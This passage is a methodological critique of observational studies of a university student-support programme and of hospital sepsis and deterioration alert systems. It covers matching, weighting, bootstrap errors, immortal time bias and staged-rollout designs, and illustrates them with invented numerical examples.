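| Outcome | Difference in the support year | Cumulative difference | Left over from earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses failed | −0.78 | −3.60 | −2.82 |
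| Courses withdrawn from | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.37 |
| Courses passed | 0.61 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Credits passed | 10.5 | 30.8 | 20.3 |

Earlier support can't explain the leftover gap, which averages 2.82 failures per student. Only 78 of the 1,859 supported students (about 4%) were supported in more than one year, and each of them would have had to avoid about 67 failures to produce that gap. Most of it probably predates the support, meaning that the supported students had already failed fewer courses than the controls. The two groups should have been equal at that point.

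Sampling error is a poor explanation for the leftover difference in failures. The researchers give no interval for the leftover differences, and the errors in the annual and cumulative figures could partly cancel or reinforce each other because both come from the same students. If the published intervals are right and the errors reinforce each other as much as possible, the 95% interval for the gap in earlier failures runs from about 0.5 to 5.1 courses, which excludes zero. The other three differences also favour the supported students, but their intervals include zero even if the errors cancel as much as possible. The subtraction is only approximate, because each published figure comes from its own outcome models.

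The reported gain in grades looks suspicious for a similar reason. For a student in the last of three years with equal course loads, a year of support would have to raise that year's marks by about 26 points to raise the cumulative mean by the reported 8.8. That would be an extraordinary effect for a programme in which the median student had a single recorded case.

A gap in earlier failures matters because students with more past failures tend to fail more later. If the outcome models had not adjusted for past failures, and each extra one predicted 0.28 more failures in the support year, the gap would account for all of the 0.78. If each predicted 0.1 more, the gap would account for a little over a third.

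The gap is odd because the researchers matched on the previous year's failures, the total numbers of courses attempted and passed, and the previous mean grade. They report that the main measures of past performance differed by less than 0.10 standard deviations. If grades had a standard deviation of 15 points, for instance, that would be a difference of less than 1.5 points. The researchers did not match on the total number of past failures, so the groups could have differed on it. The gap could also have arisen after the matching, when the researchers applied their weights.

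### Weighting students who are already matched

Matching and propensity weighting both correct for selection. Susnjak and colleagues matched the students and then applied weights based on the propensity scores from before the matching, so they corrected for selection twice.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. In it, support has no effect. Half of the matched pairs have a propensity score of 0.2 and an outcome of 10 for both students, and the other half have a propensity score of 0.8 and an outcome of 20 for both. The outcome model is poor and predicts 15 for everyone. Half of the matched students are supported, so the researchers' version of the formula gives a supported student a weight of 0.5/e and a control a weight of 0.5/(1 − e), where e is the propensity score.

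| | Pairs at 0.2, outcome 10 | Pairs at 0.8, outcome 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported student | 15 + 2.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 15 + 0.625 × 5 = 18.125 |
| Control | 15 + 0.625 × (−5) = 11.875 | 15 + 2.5 × 5 = 27.5 |
| Difference | −9.375 | −9.375 |

The formula gives an effect of about −9.4 when the true effect is zero. If every student had been given a weight of 1, it would have given the correct answer, because the outcome model's errors would have cancelled within each pair.

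The weights would be right for the sample before matching. Out of 100 students with a propensity score of 0.2, the team supports 20, and weighting lets those 20 stand for all 100. Matching each supported student to one control means that half of the students are supported at every level of the original score. The correct propensity score in the matched sample is therefore 0.5 for everyone, which makes every weight 0.5/0.5 = 1. Using the original scores gives extra weight to supported students with low scores and to controls with high scores.

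At Massey, the team is presumably most likely to contact high-risk students, who fail more courses and get lower grades. If so, the double adjustment makes support look better on every academic outcome. Support would even seem to reduce failures from years before students received it. The leftover differences fit this pattern, though an imbalance left by the matching could also produce it.

How far off the published figures are depends on the outcome models. If these are correct, their errors average zero at every propensity level and the weights add no bias. The model in the example ignores the students' records, whereas Massey's models include the matching characteristics, so they probably remove much of the problem. The researchers also ran an ordinary regression on the matched students and report that it agreed with the main results, but they don't give its estimates. The size of the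 error in the real data is unknown. The estimate is no longer doubly robust, because a correct propensity model can't make up for a wrong outcome model.

The researchers kept propensity scores between 0.10 and 0.90, and half of the matched sample was supported, so no weight should exceed 0.5/0.10 = 5. But they report a 99th percentile of about 10 for the supported students' weights, which matches 1/0.10, the maximum weight without the factor of 0.5 for the share supported. If the analysis left this factor out, the same mistake in the invented case would double the error to −18.75.

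Matching with replacement implicitly weights the controls, because a control who serves as a match five times counts five times. *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators* (Lin and Han, 2024) shows that when the number of matches per person grows with the sample, a matching estimate corrected with outcome models behaves like the standard doubly robust formula, without needing propensity weights. The correction removes the part of each pair's difference that the outcome model predicts from their records. Suppose a supported student fails one course and the matched control fails two, and the model for unsupported students predicts 1.5 failures for the supported student and 1.8 for the control. The raw difference is −1, of which −0.3 reflects their different records, so the corrected difference is −0.7.

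### Margins of error

An ordinary bootstrap for a matching study repeatedly resamples the treated people and the controls with replacement, matches them again and recalculates the estimate. *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators* (Abadie and Imbens, 2008) proves that this generally gives the wrong margin of error, even when the analyst matches on a single characteristic and the estimate is sound in large samples.

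Redrawing the data at random changes how often each control serves as a match. A redraw leaves out about 37% of the controls and includes others two or more times. A treated person whose nearest control is missing gets the next nearest, while duplicates of one treated person all go to the same control. *Double Robust Mass-Imputation with Matching Estimators* (2021) gives as the main reason for the failure that redrawing doesn't preserve the pattern of reuse, which the estimate's precision depends on. More data doesn't help, because a redraw still omits the same share of controls.

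The bootstrap can overstate or understate the variance. In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie and Imbens (2006) worked out a simple case with one match per treated person. The bootstrap overstated the variance by 74% when there were far fewer treated people than controls, and by 19% when the groups were the same size. It understated the variance by 17% when treated people greatly outnumbered controls. In simulations with 100 people in each group, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so about 97% of the time. This error is modest, but it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Lin and Han traced the failure to the fixed number of matches and proved that the ordinary bootstrap works if that number increases with the sample at a suitable rate. Massey used at most two matches, regardless of the number of students.

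Susnjak and colleagues instead resampled the rows of matched students without repeating the matching. *Treatment bootstrapping* (2023) cites a proof that resampling whole matched sets is valid, but the proof covers matching without replacement, in which each control appears only once. At Massey, one control can appear in several rows, and the researchers' method treats those rows as independent.

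Suppose 100 supported students share 25 controls, each used four times. The controls' average then rests on 25 people instead of 100. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the true standard error is 58% larger than the one from redrawing rows. The researchers don't report how often they reused controls. Their interval for failed courses, −1.34 to −0.17, would reach zero if it were about 30% wider. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the propensity and outcome models, which they did not refit for each redraw.

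The Rosenbaum bounds can't reveal any of these problems, because they assume that the pairs are otherwise well matched and independent. The calculation uses the raw differences within pairs, without the weights or the outcome models, so it doesn't test the figure of −0.78. Two of the three outcomes that stayed significant at Γ = 2.5 are cumulative grades, which include marks from before the support. If the supported students already had better marks than their controls, these two outcomes could stay significant even if support did nothing.

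### The dispute over propensity score matching

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object to propensity score matching itself. Two quite different students can have the same propensity score, such as one with poor grades and few outside commitments and another with better grades and a full-time job. Matching on the score therefore imitates an experiment that assigns people by coin flip, in which the groups are alike only on average. Matching directly on people's characteristics can imitate a better experiment, which pairs similar people and then flips a coin within each pair.

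More surprisingly, they claim that stricter propensity matching can make the groups less alike. Once the scores are well balanced, a tighter caliper removes pairs more or less at random with respect to everything else. They illustrate this with a treated group and a control group that each contain one man and one woman, so the groups are balanced by sex. Dropping one person at random from each group leaves a man matched with a woman half the time.

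King and Nielsen call this the propensity score matching paradox. They demonstrated it in simulations with 100 treated people, 100 controls and a true effect of 2. As they discarded the worst matches, the estimates from 512 regression models first moved closer together and then spread apart. A researcher who picked the largest estimate would have been increasingly wrong. Matching directly on the characteristics produced no such reversal. In data from two published studies, on civic education in Kenya and cuts in foreign aid, discarding the worst propensity score matches made the groups less alike from the start.

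Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the paradox comes from how its proponents measure imbalance. If a treated person is five years older than the control in one pair and five years younger in the next, the average age difference is zero, but the average distance within pairs is five years. Such mismatches are random when the propensity scores are equal and the analyst has measured every confounder, so they don't bias the estimate. Discarding pairs shrinks the sample, so larger chance differences are normal, as in a small randomised trial. Wan also objects that the bias in the simulations comes from choosing the largest of 512 estimates, and sees no reason to keep tightening a caliper after the groups are balanced. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations, the width Massey used, can remove over 90% of the bias from measured confounders.

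Part of the disagreement is about which error matters. Wan is right that chance mismatches average out over many samples, but a researcher has only one sample, and King and Nielsen care about how wrong the estimate from that sample may be. They also assume that researchers will try several models and favour some results over others. They still accept propensity scores for weighting and regression adjustment.

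King and Nielsen's objection applies only weakly to Massey's matching, because Massey used the propensity score only to rule out poor candidates and chose among the rest by a distance that includes the students' characteristics. King and Nielsen expect a propensity step followed by direct matching to give much the same sample as direct matching alone. A milder form of their concern remains, because the risk score makes up three quarters of that distance and students with very different records can have the same risk score. Wan's defence also doesn't account for the gap of 2.82 earlier failures, which is too large to be due to chance if the published intervals are roughly right.

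### What a reanalysis should do

Massey could settle most of these points with its existing records. For each month, the analyst would match students the team first contacted that month to enrolled students who had not yet had support, by the previous month's risk score. Controls who got support later would stay in the comparison, so the result would be the effect of support now compared with carrying on as usual.

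The analyst should weight the matched pairs equally, apart from any reuse of controls, and correct for remaining differences with an outcome model. Reporting the plain difference in failures beside the corrected one would show how much the estimate depends on the model. For the margin of error, Abadie and Imbens recommend their own variance formula or repeated estimates on smaller subsamples. *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects* (Otsu and Rai, 2015) gives a modified bootstrap that redraws the unexplained part of each person's outcome but keeps fixed the number of times each control is used as a match.

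Two quick calculations on the existing matched sample would help to locate the source of the earlier gap. The first compares the two groups' total failures up to 31 December, before the support began, with equal weights. A difference near 2.8 would mean that the gap remained after matching. The second repeats the published balance checks with the propensity weights applied. If the groups are similar before weighting and different afterwards, the weighting produced the gap.

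A placebo test would go further by estimating the effect of support on something it can't have changed, such as courses failed in the previous year. The researchers matched on that outcome, so the existing design would give an estimate close to zero even if the groups differed in other ways. The analyst would have to remove the previous year's failures from the matching, the propensity model and the outcome models, along with every variable that partly contains them, such as total courses passed and the mean grade. That includes the current risk score, because recent failures are among its strongest inputs.

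The whole design has to move back a year. For a student the team first supported in May 2024, the frozen record would end on 31 December 2022, the risk score would come from April 2023, and the outcome would be courses failed in 2023. The controls would need to have been enrolled and still unsupported in May 2024, as the supported student was just before the contact. Only students with long enough records could be included.

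Support that began in 2024 can't have changed the results from 2023, but the placebo estimate needn't be zero. The team looks for students who are doing badly, so the supported students may well have failed more courses than their controls in 2023. The team's preference for struggling students couldn't explain why they had failed fewer, if that were the result. A placebo estimate near −0.78 would mean that a difference as large as the published effect can appear in this design without any support.

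## Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins: comparing answered and unanswered alerts

Massey's controls were students with no recorded support, but a hospital with an alert system can use patients whose alerts nobody answered in time. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals use the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to flag patients who probably have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Adams and colleagues compared answered and unanswered TREWS alerts.

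TREWS calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and medical history. The developers set the trigger threshold separately at each hospital, so that the system would have caught 80% of the sepsis cases in that hospital's past records (Henry, Adams et al., 2021, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*). An alert is only an icon in the patient list, so a clinician can ignore it. Clicking on it opens a page that explains the alert and asks whether the patient has sepsis. Answering yes confirms the alert, and answering no dismisses it.

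Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, including 82% of the 9,805 that involved sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 73% of the alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies adjusted mortality of about 14.3% in the confirmed group and 17.6% in the other. Johns Hopkins and the TREWS researchers Henry and Saria are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, a company Saria founded.

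### What a confirmation measures

The 3.3-point difference estimates the effect of responding promptly to an alert, not of having TREWS. Both groups had alerts, so if the icon alone makes a nurse watch a patient more closely, both groups benefit and the comparison doesn't measure that benefit. It also leaves out the sepsis cases TREWS didn't flag and the time clinicians spent on false alarms. Measuring the effect of the system requires a comparison with similar patients in hospitals without it, matched at the moment they would have triggered an alert.

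Confirming an alert also means diagnosing sepsis, so the unconfirmed group includes alerts that nobody opened, alerts that clinicians confirmed late, and alerts that they opened promptly and dismissed. Researchers running a trial could instruct clinicians to evaluate every alert within three hours, but they couldn't instruct them to conclude that the patient has sepsis.

Henry and colleagues found that, among patients with sepsis, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours, and 1.12 hours sooner when a clinician had evaluated it within three hours, whether or not they confirmed it. A clinician who has already recognised sepsis will order antibiotics and also confirm the alert, so the 1.85-hour figure partly reflects the diagnosis. The 1.12-hour figure is closer to the effect of a policy that a hospital could adopt.

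The time saved on antibiotics allows a rough check on the mortality result. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, cite a 4% to 7% increase in adult mortality risk for each hour that antibiotics are delayed. If that is causal, giving them 1.85 hours sooner would reduce mortality by about 7% to 12%. The reported reduction of 18.7% is larger, although its interval (9.4% to 27.0%) overlaps this range. Patients whose alerts were confirmed may also have received other treatments sooner, or they may have been more likely to survive anyway. Azamfirei and colleagues regard the result as an association that could reflect confounding, because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses.

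### Which alerts clinicians answered

Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison is not affected by differences between patients who reached the trigger threshold and those who didn't. But clinicians still chose which alerts to answer and how to respond.

Henry and colleagues found that working in the emergency department and having recently used TREWS each made a clinician about 1.2 times as likely to evaluate an alert within three hours. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert in that time when their unit had recently had many alerts. These differences between clinicians and shifts improve overlap, as staff discretion did at Massey, but they are not as good as randomisation because a busy unit may also give worse care in other ways.

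The decision to dismiss an alert depended more on the patient. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians more often dismissed alerts for those who were severely ill overall, perhaps because other illnesses seemed to explain the symptoms. This would make confirming an alert look more beneficial than it is. Clinicians also dismissed alerts more often for younger patients, which would have the opposite effect. An analyst can adjust for age and recorded severity, but not for what a clinician sees at the bedside. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in which clinicians stressed these visible cues. One emergency physician said that TREWS can't help with cues it has no access to.

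The definition of sepsis may introduce another bias. Henry and colleagues later identified sepsis from the records by looking for organ dysfunction within 48 hours of orders that indicated a suspected infection. A clinician who confirms an alert is more likely to place such orders, so the clinician's response can affect which patients count as having sepsis.

Suppose the confirmed and dismissed groups each contain 100 severely ill patients, of whom 20 die, and 50 milder cases, of whom one dies, and that the response to the alert does not affect mortality. If confirmation leads to tests for everyone, all 150 confirmed patients count as sepsis cases and their mortality is 14%. If the milder patients with dismissed alerts are never tested, only the 100 severe cases in that group count and their mortality is 20%. To avoid this bias, the analyst would have to include every alert, or select patients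 using only information already in the record when the alert appeared.

### Deaths before anyone responds

The three-hour window is a grace period, a fixed time after time zero during which a response still counts as prompt. Sorting patients by what happened during that period creates immortal time, because patients in the prompt-response group had to live long enough for someone to confirm the alert.

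Suppose there are 1,000 alerts and 30 patients die before anyone responds. Clinicians confirm 60% of the other 970 alerts, and 10% of these patients die later whether or not a clinician confirmed the alert. The confirmed group has 582 patients and a mortality of 10%. The unconfirmed group has the other 388 patients plus the 30 early deaths, so about 69 of 418 patients die, or 16.5%. Confirming an alert therefore appears to reduce mortality by 6.5 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example.

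The published comparison is open to this bias, because its groups depend on what happened in the three hours after the alert. An early death counts against the unconfirmed group unless the analyst removes it or counts it in both groups. The resulting bias is

(f / u) × (1 − m),

where f is the share of all patients who die before a response, u is the share in the unconfirmed group, and m is later mortality. If u was 40% and m was 14.3%, f would have to be about 1.5% to produce the whole 3.3 points. That is 106 of the 6,877 patients, or about a tenth of all the deaths.

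It seems unlikely that so many patients died within three hours. If the deaths were spread evenly over a week, about 19 would fall in the first three hours, and the bias would be at most 0.6 points. Deaths from sepsis may cluster early, so the real figure could be higher. Even so, early deaths probably explain only a small part of the result. Selection by clinicians and the definition of sepsis are more serious concerns.

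### Copying each patient into both groups

At the moment of the alert, nobody knows which group a patient will end up in. The clone-censor-weight method therefore puts a copy of each patient in both. Hansford and colleagues illustrate it with lung cancer surgery, using a six-month grace period. For TREWS, the two strategies would be "confirm within three hours" and "do not confirm within three hours".

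1. The analyst makes two copies of each patient's record at the alert and assigns one to each strategy. The two groups start out identical.
2. The analyst censors a copy, meaning stops following it, when the real patient's care departs from the assigned strategy. A copy in the "do not confirm" group leaves when a clinician confirms the alert. A copy in the "confirm" group leaves at three hours if nobody has.
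3. The analyst gives more weight to the remaining copies so that they also represent similar patients whose copies have left.

In the example with 1,000 alerts, the 30 early deaths now count in both groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose clinicians make all their decisions at the three-hour mark. In the "confirm" group, 582 of the 970 surviving copies remain, so each gets a weight of 970/582 = 1.67. Their 58.2 later deaths count as 97, and adding the 30 early deaths gives 127 deaths per 1,000 patients. In the "do not confirm" group, 388 copies remain with a weight of 2.5, and their 38.8 later deaths also count as 97. Estimated mortality is therefore 12.7% under both strategies, which is the correct result.

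Every remaining copy in a group gets the same weight in this example because clinicians confirmed alerts at random. In real data, the weights have to reflect how likely each kind of patient was to remain in the group. In the next example, no patients die early and confirmation again has no effect, but clinicians confirm 80% of alerts for milder patients and 40% for severely ill ones.

| Group | Milder patients (5% die) | Severely ill patients (25% die) | Mortality |
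|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the alert | 500 | 500 | 15% |
| Confirmed, unweighted | 400 | 200 | 11.7% |
| Not confirmed, unweighted | 100 | 300 | 20% |
| Confirmed, weighted | 400 × 1.25 = 500 | 200 × 2.5 = 500 | 15% |
| Not confirmed, weighted | 100 × 5 = 500 | 300 × 1.67 = 500 | 15% |

Each weight is 1 divided by the probability of remaining, given the patient's recorded history, so the result depends on a good model of that probability.

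When responses arrive throughout the grace period, the analyst divides it into short intervals and multiplies together the probabilities that a copy remains in the analysis through each one. *Timing of nebulized colistimethate sodium following bronchodilator airway conditioning in hospital-acquired pneumonia*, a 2026 study of an inhaled antibiotic, does this for a 90-minute grace period in five-minute steps. A three-hour grace period would have 36 such steps. If a patient's alert has a 98% chance of remaining unconfirmed in each step, it has a 48% chance of remaining unconfirmed for all three hours, so a copy whose alert does so gets a weight of 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

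Short intervals cause more trouble for the "confirm" group. Once a clinician confirms an alert before the deadline, that copy has followed the strategy and can't be censored for breaking it later. Copies are censored only at the deadline, so the patients confirmed in the last interval have to represent all those still unconfirmed. Suppose clinicians confirm 700 of 1,000 alerts in time, five of them in the last five minutes. Those five patients have to represent themselves and the 300 whose alerts remain unconfirmed, so each gets a weight of 61. A longer final interval would spread the weight over more patients but record the timing less precisely.

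### Landmark analysis and time-varying exposure

A landmark analysis is simpler. It starts follow-up at a fixed time after the alert, excludes patients who have died or left by then, and groups the rest by whether their alert has been answered. With a landmark at three hours, 970 patients remain in the first example, and mortality is 10% in both groups.

The drawback is that the result applies only to patients who survive to the landmark. The same kind of restriction shrank the effect in Gonçalves and Suzuki's hypothetical trial, and it can exclude most patients. *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time* (Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of implanted defibrillators in dialysis patients whose hearts had stopped, in which only 26% were still alive at the 30-day landmark. For sepsis alerts the landmark comes after only three hours, so a landmark analysis would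 probably exclude few patients and be a useful check on the published result.

A time-varying exposure model keeps everyone and lets each patient's status change. A patient counts as unconfirmed from the alert until the confirmation, and as confirmed afterwards. The usual version is a Cox model, in which the death rate at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp[βA(t) + γX].

Here h₀(t) is the baseline death rate, A(t) switches from 0 to 1 at the confirmation, X is the patient's recorded condition at the alert, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for confirmation. At each death, the model compares the patient who died with everyone still at risk. The 30 early deaths don't affect the estimate of β, because nobody had a confirmed alert yet.

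Wang and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with a true hazard ratio of 1.65. The time-varying model and a series of imitation trials, each with its own time zero, gave estimates that were almost exactly right on average. Landmark analyses gave somewhat low estimates. Cloning gave average hazard ratios of roughly 1.14 to 1.44, depending on the scenario and the grace period.

The simulation put cloning at a disadvantage because treatment started at a steady rate throughout follow-up. This left no natural grace period, and many patients in the "no treatment" group could start treatment after the chosen grace period ended. The simulation also had no confounding, which favoured the time-varying model. Thomas and colleagues warned that the standard time-varying model is invalid when treatment and the patient's condition affect each other over time, as they do in a real hospital.

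Wang and colleagues also reanalysed the records of 103 heart transplant candidates from the 1970s, 69 of whom received a transplant.

| Method | Hazard ratio for death after transplant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ever against never transplanted, from study entry | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Landmark at 20 days | 1.36 | 0.77 to 2.42 |
| Landmark at 40 days | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.65 |
| Landmark at 60 days | 0.62 | 0.30 to 1.28 |
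| Time-varying exposure | 0.92 | 0.51 to 1.66 |
| Cloning, 20-day grace period | 1.31 | 0.90 to 2.06 |
| Cloning, 40-day grace period | 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.41 |
| Cloning, 60-day grace period | 0.84 | 0.59 to 1.17 |

The first method makes transplants look very effective, but every other interval in the table is consistent with no effect. The landmark and cloning estimates also vary considerably with the time the analyst picks. *Methodological Challenges of Emulating a Target Trial* (2026) criticises landmark analyses because this choice is arbitrary, and recommends cloning for questions about when to start treatment. But cloning has a similar problem when the grace period is arbitrary. The TREWS cut-off is less arbitrary because US and international sepsis treatment guidelines use a three-hour window.

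### Checking the censoring weights

Researchers often don't check the weights that a clone-censor-weight analysis depends on. *Risk-set reconstruction balance* (Nonomiya, 2026) cites a review of 113 such studies, only 42 of which assessed whether weighting had balanced the patients' characteristics.

The usual check compares the two groups at the end of the grace period. Nonomiya shows that this can wrongly suggest a problem with the weights if some patients have already died. If one strategy saves more frail patients, its survivors will be frailer on average, even when the weights are correct. In a simulation with many early events and a correct censoring model, the groups differed by 0.40 standard deviations on a characteristic that predicted the outcome.

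Nonomiya proposes two other comparisons. The first asks whether the copies that remain after a censoring step, once weighted, resemble everyone who was in the group just before it:

(weighted average of those who remain − average just before censoring) / standard deviation just before censoring.

The earlier averages include any weights from previous steps. In the example with two levels of severity, half of the patients were severely ill before censoring. Without weights, a third of the confirmed patients were severely ill, so the measure is (0.333 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.33. With the correct weights, the share returns to a half and the measure is zero.

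The second comparison is between the original population and the whole current group, including patients who have already had the outcome, to see whether the two still resemble each other. This measure stayed near 0.05 in the simulation with many early events, but reached 0.45 in another simulation where the weights did not account for patients who had dropped out. The first comparison did not reveal that problem because the censoring model was correct.

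Nonomiya tried the checks on a public dataset of 1,590 synthetic Medicare patients discharged after a heart attack. The original censoring model used age, sex and kidney disease. After weighting, the patients who remained at day 30 still differed by 0.245 standard deviations in whether they had recently collected another prescription. Adding recent healthcare use to the model cut this to 0.018. The estimated difference in risk between starting an antiplatelet drug within 90 days and within 30 days changed only slightly, from −3.6 to −4.5 percentage points, and both intervals included zero.

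Balanced groups can still give an unreliable estimate if a few patients have very large weights. Nonomiya therefore also recommends reporting the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. In the example with five late confirmations, 695 patients have a weight of 1 and five have a weight of 61, so the effective sample size is only about 52, compared with 700 actual patients. In two of Nonomiya's simulations with unstable weights, the 95% intervals for one of the comparisons contained the true effect only 50% and 65% of the time, even though the balance checks rarely flagged a problem.

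Nonomiya proves that none of these checks can detect unmeasured confounding, so they wouldn't reveal bias from the bedside cues clinicians act on.

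## Deterioration alerts at Kaiser Permanente: scoring hospitals that had no alerts

The Johns Hopkins comparison lacked patients from hospitals without an alert system. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 21 hospitals, had such patients for several years because it introduced its system in stages. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared ward patients who reached the trigger threshold at hospitals with the system to those who reached it at hospitals still waiting for the system.

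Every hour, the system gives each ward patient a risk score, which is the probability that the patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Deterioration means an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward. The model is a logistic regression whose inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and time in hospital. Its developers fitted it to 649,418 hospitalisations from 2010 to 2013. At the trigger threshold of 8%, the system generates about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations.

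Ward staff don't see the score. Specially trained nurses monitor the alerts remotely, review the patient's record and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol (which may include a move to intensive care), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser extended the programme to the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019.

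### Virtual alerts

Hospitals without the programme had no alerts in their logs, but they recorded the vital signs and test results that would have produced them. The analysts used these to calculate which alerts patients would have triggered if the system had been on, and called them virtual alerts.

1. They calculated the score retrospectively for patients at all the hospitals, at admission, every hour after that and whenever a patient changed unit.
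2. They kept the hospitalisations in which the score reached the threshold. Time zero was the first real or virtual alert.
3. They put a hospitalisation in the intervention group if the programme was running at that hospital on that date, and otherwise in the comparison group.
4. They counted deaths over the 30 days after time zero.

The second step removes selection by the score. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients and the programme has no effect. At each hospital, 20 of the 100 patients who cross the threshold die, as do nine of the other 900. Mortality is 20% among the first hospital's alerted patients, compared with 2.9% among all patients at the second. Among the second hospital's 100 patients with virtual alerts, it is also 20%.

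The third step solves the timing problem. The hospital and the date are both known at time zero, so patients don't have to survive a waiting period to count in the intervention group, as they did at Johns Hopkins. A patient who dies ten minutes after a real alert is counted as a death in that group. Patients whose alerts the remote nurse judged unimportant are also included, because the comparison is between having the programme and not having it, whatever the staff did with each alert. The estimate covers everyone who crosses the threshold, whereas a comparison of patients just above and just below it applies only to those with scores near 8%.

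Of 548,838 hospitalisations that began on the wards between August 2015 and February 2019, 43,949 reached the threshold. The programme was running for 15,487 of these and not for the other 28,462. The two groups had similar average ages (68 and 67) and almost equal scores for physiological instability at admission (97.8 and 98.3 on a scale that runs to 414).

Time zero was defined slightly differently in the two groups. At hospitals with the programme, the analysts calculated a score whenever the system issued a real alert, as well as every hour. A patient who reached 8% only briefly, between two hourly readings, could enter the intervention group but would not have entered the comparison group at a hospital without the programme. If these extra patients were less ill, they would make the programme look better. For example, adding five patients with 10% mortality to 100 with 20% mortality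 lowers the average to 19.5%. Using only the hourly scores in both groups would avoid this problem.

### Separating the programme from the calendar

Mortality in the 30 days after the alert was 15.8% with the programme and 20.4% without. It was also lower after activation than before at each of the 19 hospitals. But hospital care may have been improving over that period anyway.

A staged rollout helps because, on most dates, only some hospitals have the programme. In this invented example, hospital A starts the programme at the beginning of the second year, while hospital B is still waiting for it.

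| | Mortality in year 1 | Mortality in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| Hospital B | 24% | 23% | −1 point |

The change at hospital B is an estimate of how mortality at A would have changed without the programme, so the estimated effect at A is −3 points. A's lower starting mortality doesn't matter, because the method compares each hospital with its own past.

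Escobar and colleagues extended this to 19 hospitals with a regression model:

log(risk of death) = hospital + trend(date) + β × programme + γX.

The first term gives each hospital its own baseline. The second is a flexible curve, shared by all hospitals, for the change in mortality over time. The programme variable is 1 when the programme was running and 0 otherwise, and exp(β) is the relative risk. X contains the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, existing illnesses, physiological instability at admission, resuscitation instructions and membership of Kaiser's health plan. It also contains whether the patient was admitted in winter, the score at the first alert and the hours from admission to that alert.

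The adjusted relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). The raw ratio was 0.77, so the adjustments removed more than a quarter of the apparent reduction. At the adjusted relative risk, the alerted patients' mortality would have been about 18.8% without the programme, instead of 15.8%. The researchers' estimate of the absolute difference is somewhat larger, at 3.8 percentage points. They convert this to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward hospitalisations (1.2 to 4.8), and to 520 a year across about 153,000 annual hospitalisations. The figure of 520 looks too high, since 3.0 per 1,000 of 153,000 is about 460.

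The main weakness is the order of the rollout. Kaiser started with the three hospitals that had the most expected deaths and other outcomes, in random order. It scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when the implementation teams were free. Because Kaiser did not randomise the order across all 19 hospitals, the shared trend is an assumption. If the early hospitals were improving by an extra percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to the programme, the estimated effect would include much of that improvement. The first three hospitals matter most because they supplied 48% of the hospitalisations in the intervention group.

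The last six weeks of the study have no comparison group, because no hospital was still waiting for alerts after 14 January 2019. The analysts also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as alive. The longest follow-up they report is 3.6 years, which suggests that follow-up stopped at about the end of the study, before some patients who triggered alerts in February 2019 had completed their 30 days. These patients were all in the intervention group. With about 1,000 alerted hospitalisations a month, and if deaths were spread evenly over the 30 days, the missed deaths would lower that group's measured mortality by about half a percentage point. The real figure is probably smaller, because deaths tend to come soon after an alert.

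It is harder to explain how the programme saved lives. The researchers found no clinically significant differences between the groups in treatments, how often staff measured vital signs, or changes to resuscitation instructions. Patients in the intervention group were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The researchers say they can't rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause.

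### Patients who never triggered an alert

A rapid-response nurse who is with an alerted patient can't attend to others, so the programme could have helped alerted patients while making care worse for the rest. To check for this, Escobar and colleagues applied the same model to the 504,889 ward hospitalisations in which the score never reached the threshold. These patients had no alert, real or virtual, so their follow-up started at admission.

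Their relative risk of death within 30 days was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), which is no sign of harm. About 4.2% of them died, so even the upper limit of 1.02 would mean less than one extra death per 1,000 hospitalisations, compared with the estimated three deaths avoided.

The same patients also provide a check on the main result, because a general improvement in care that the trend curve failed to capture should have helped them too. If such an improvement caused the 3% reduction in their deaths, and alerted patients benefited equally, the relative risk for the programme itself would be 0.84/0.97, or about 0.87, so most of the effect would remain. The result for intensive care is less reassuring. Admissions fell by 9% among alerted patients, but they also fell by 6% (1% to 11%) among patients for whom nobody received an alert. The programme may have changed how whole hospitals used their intensive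 care beds, or the change may have had another cause.

### When the programme changes the scores

Virtual alerts make the groups comparable only if the programme doesn't affect which patients cross the threshold. Using the first alert of each hospitalisation helps, because no earlier alert in that stay can have changed the score. Later scores are less reliable, because an alert may lead to treatment that lowers them.

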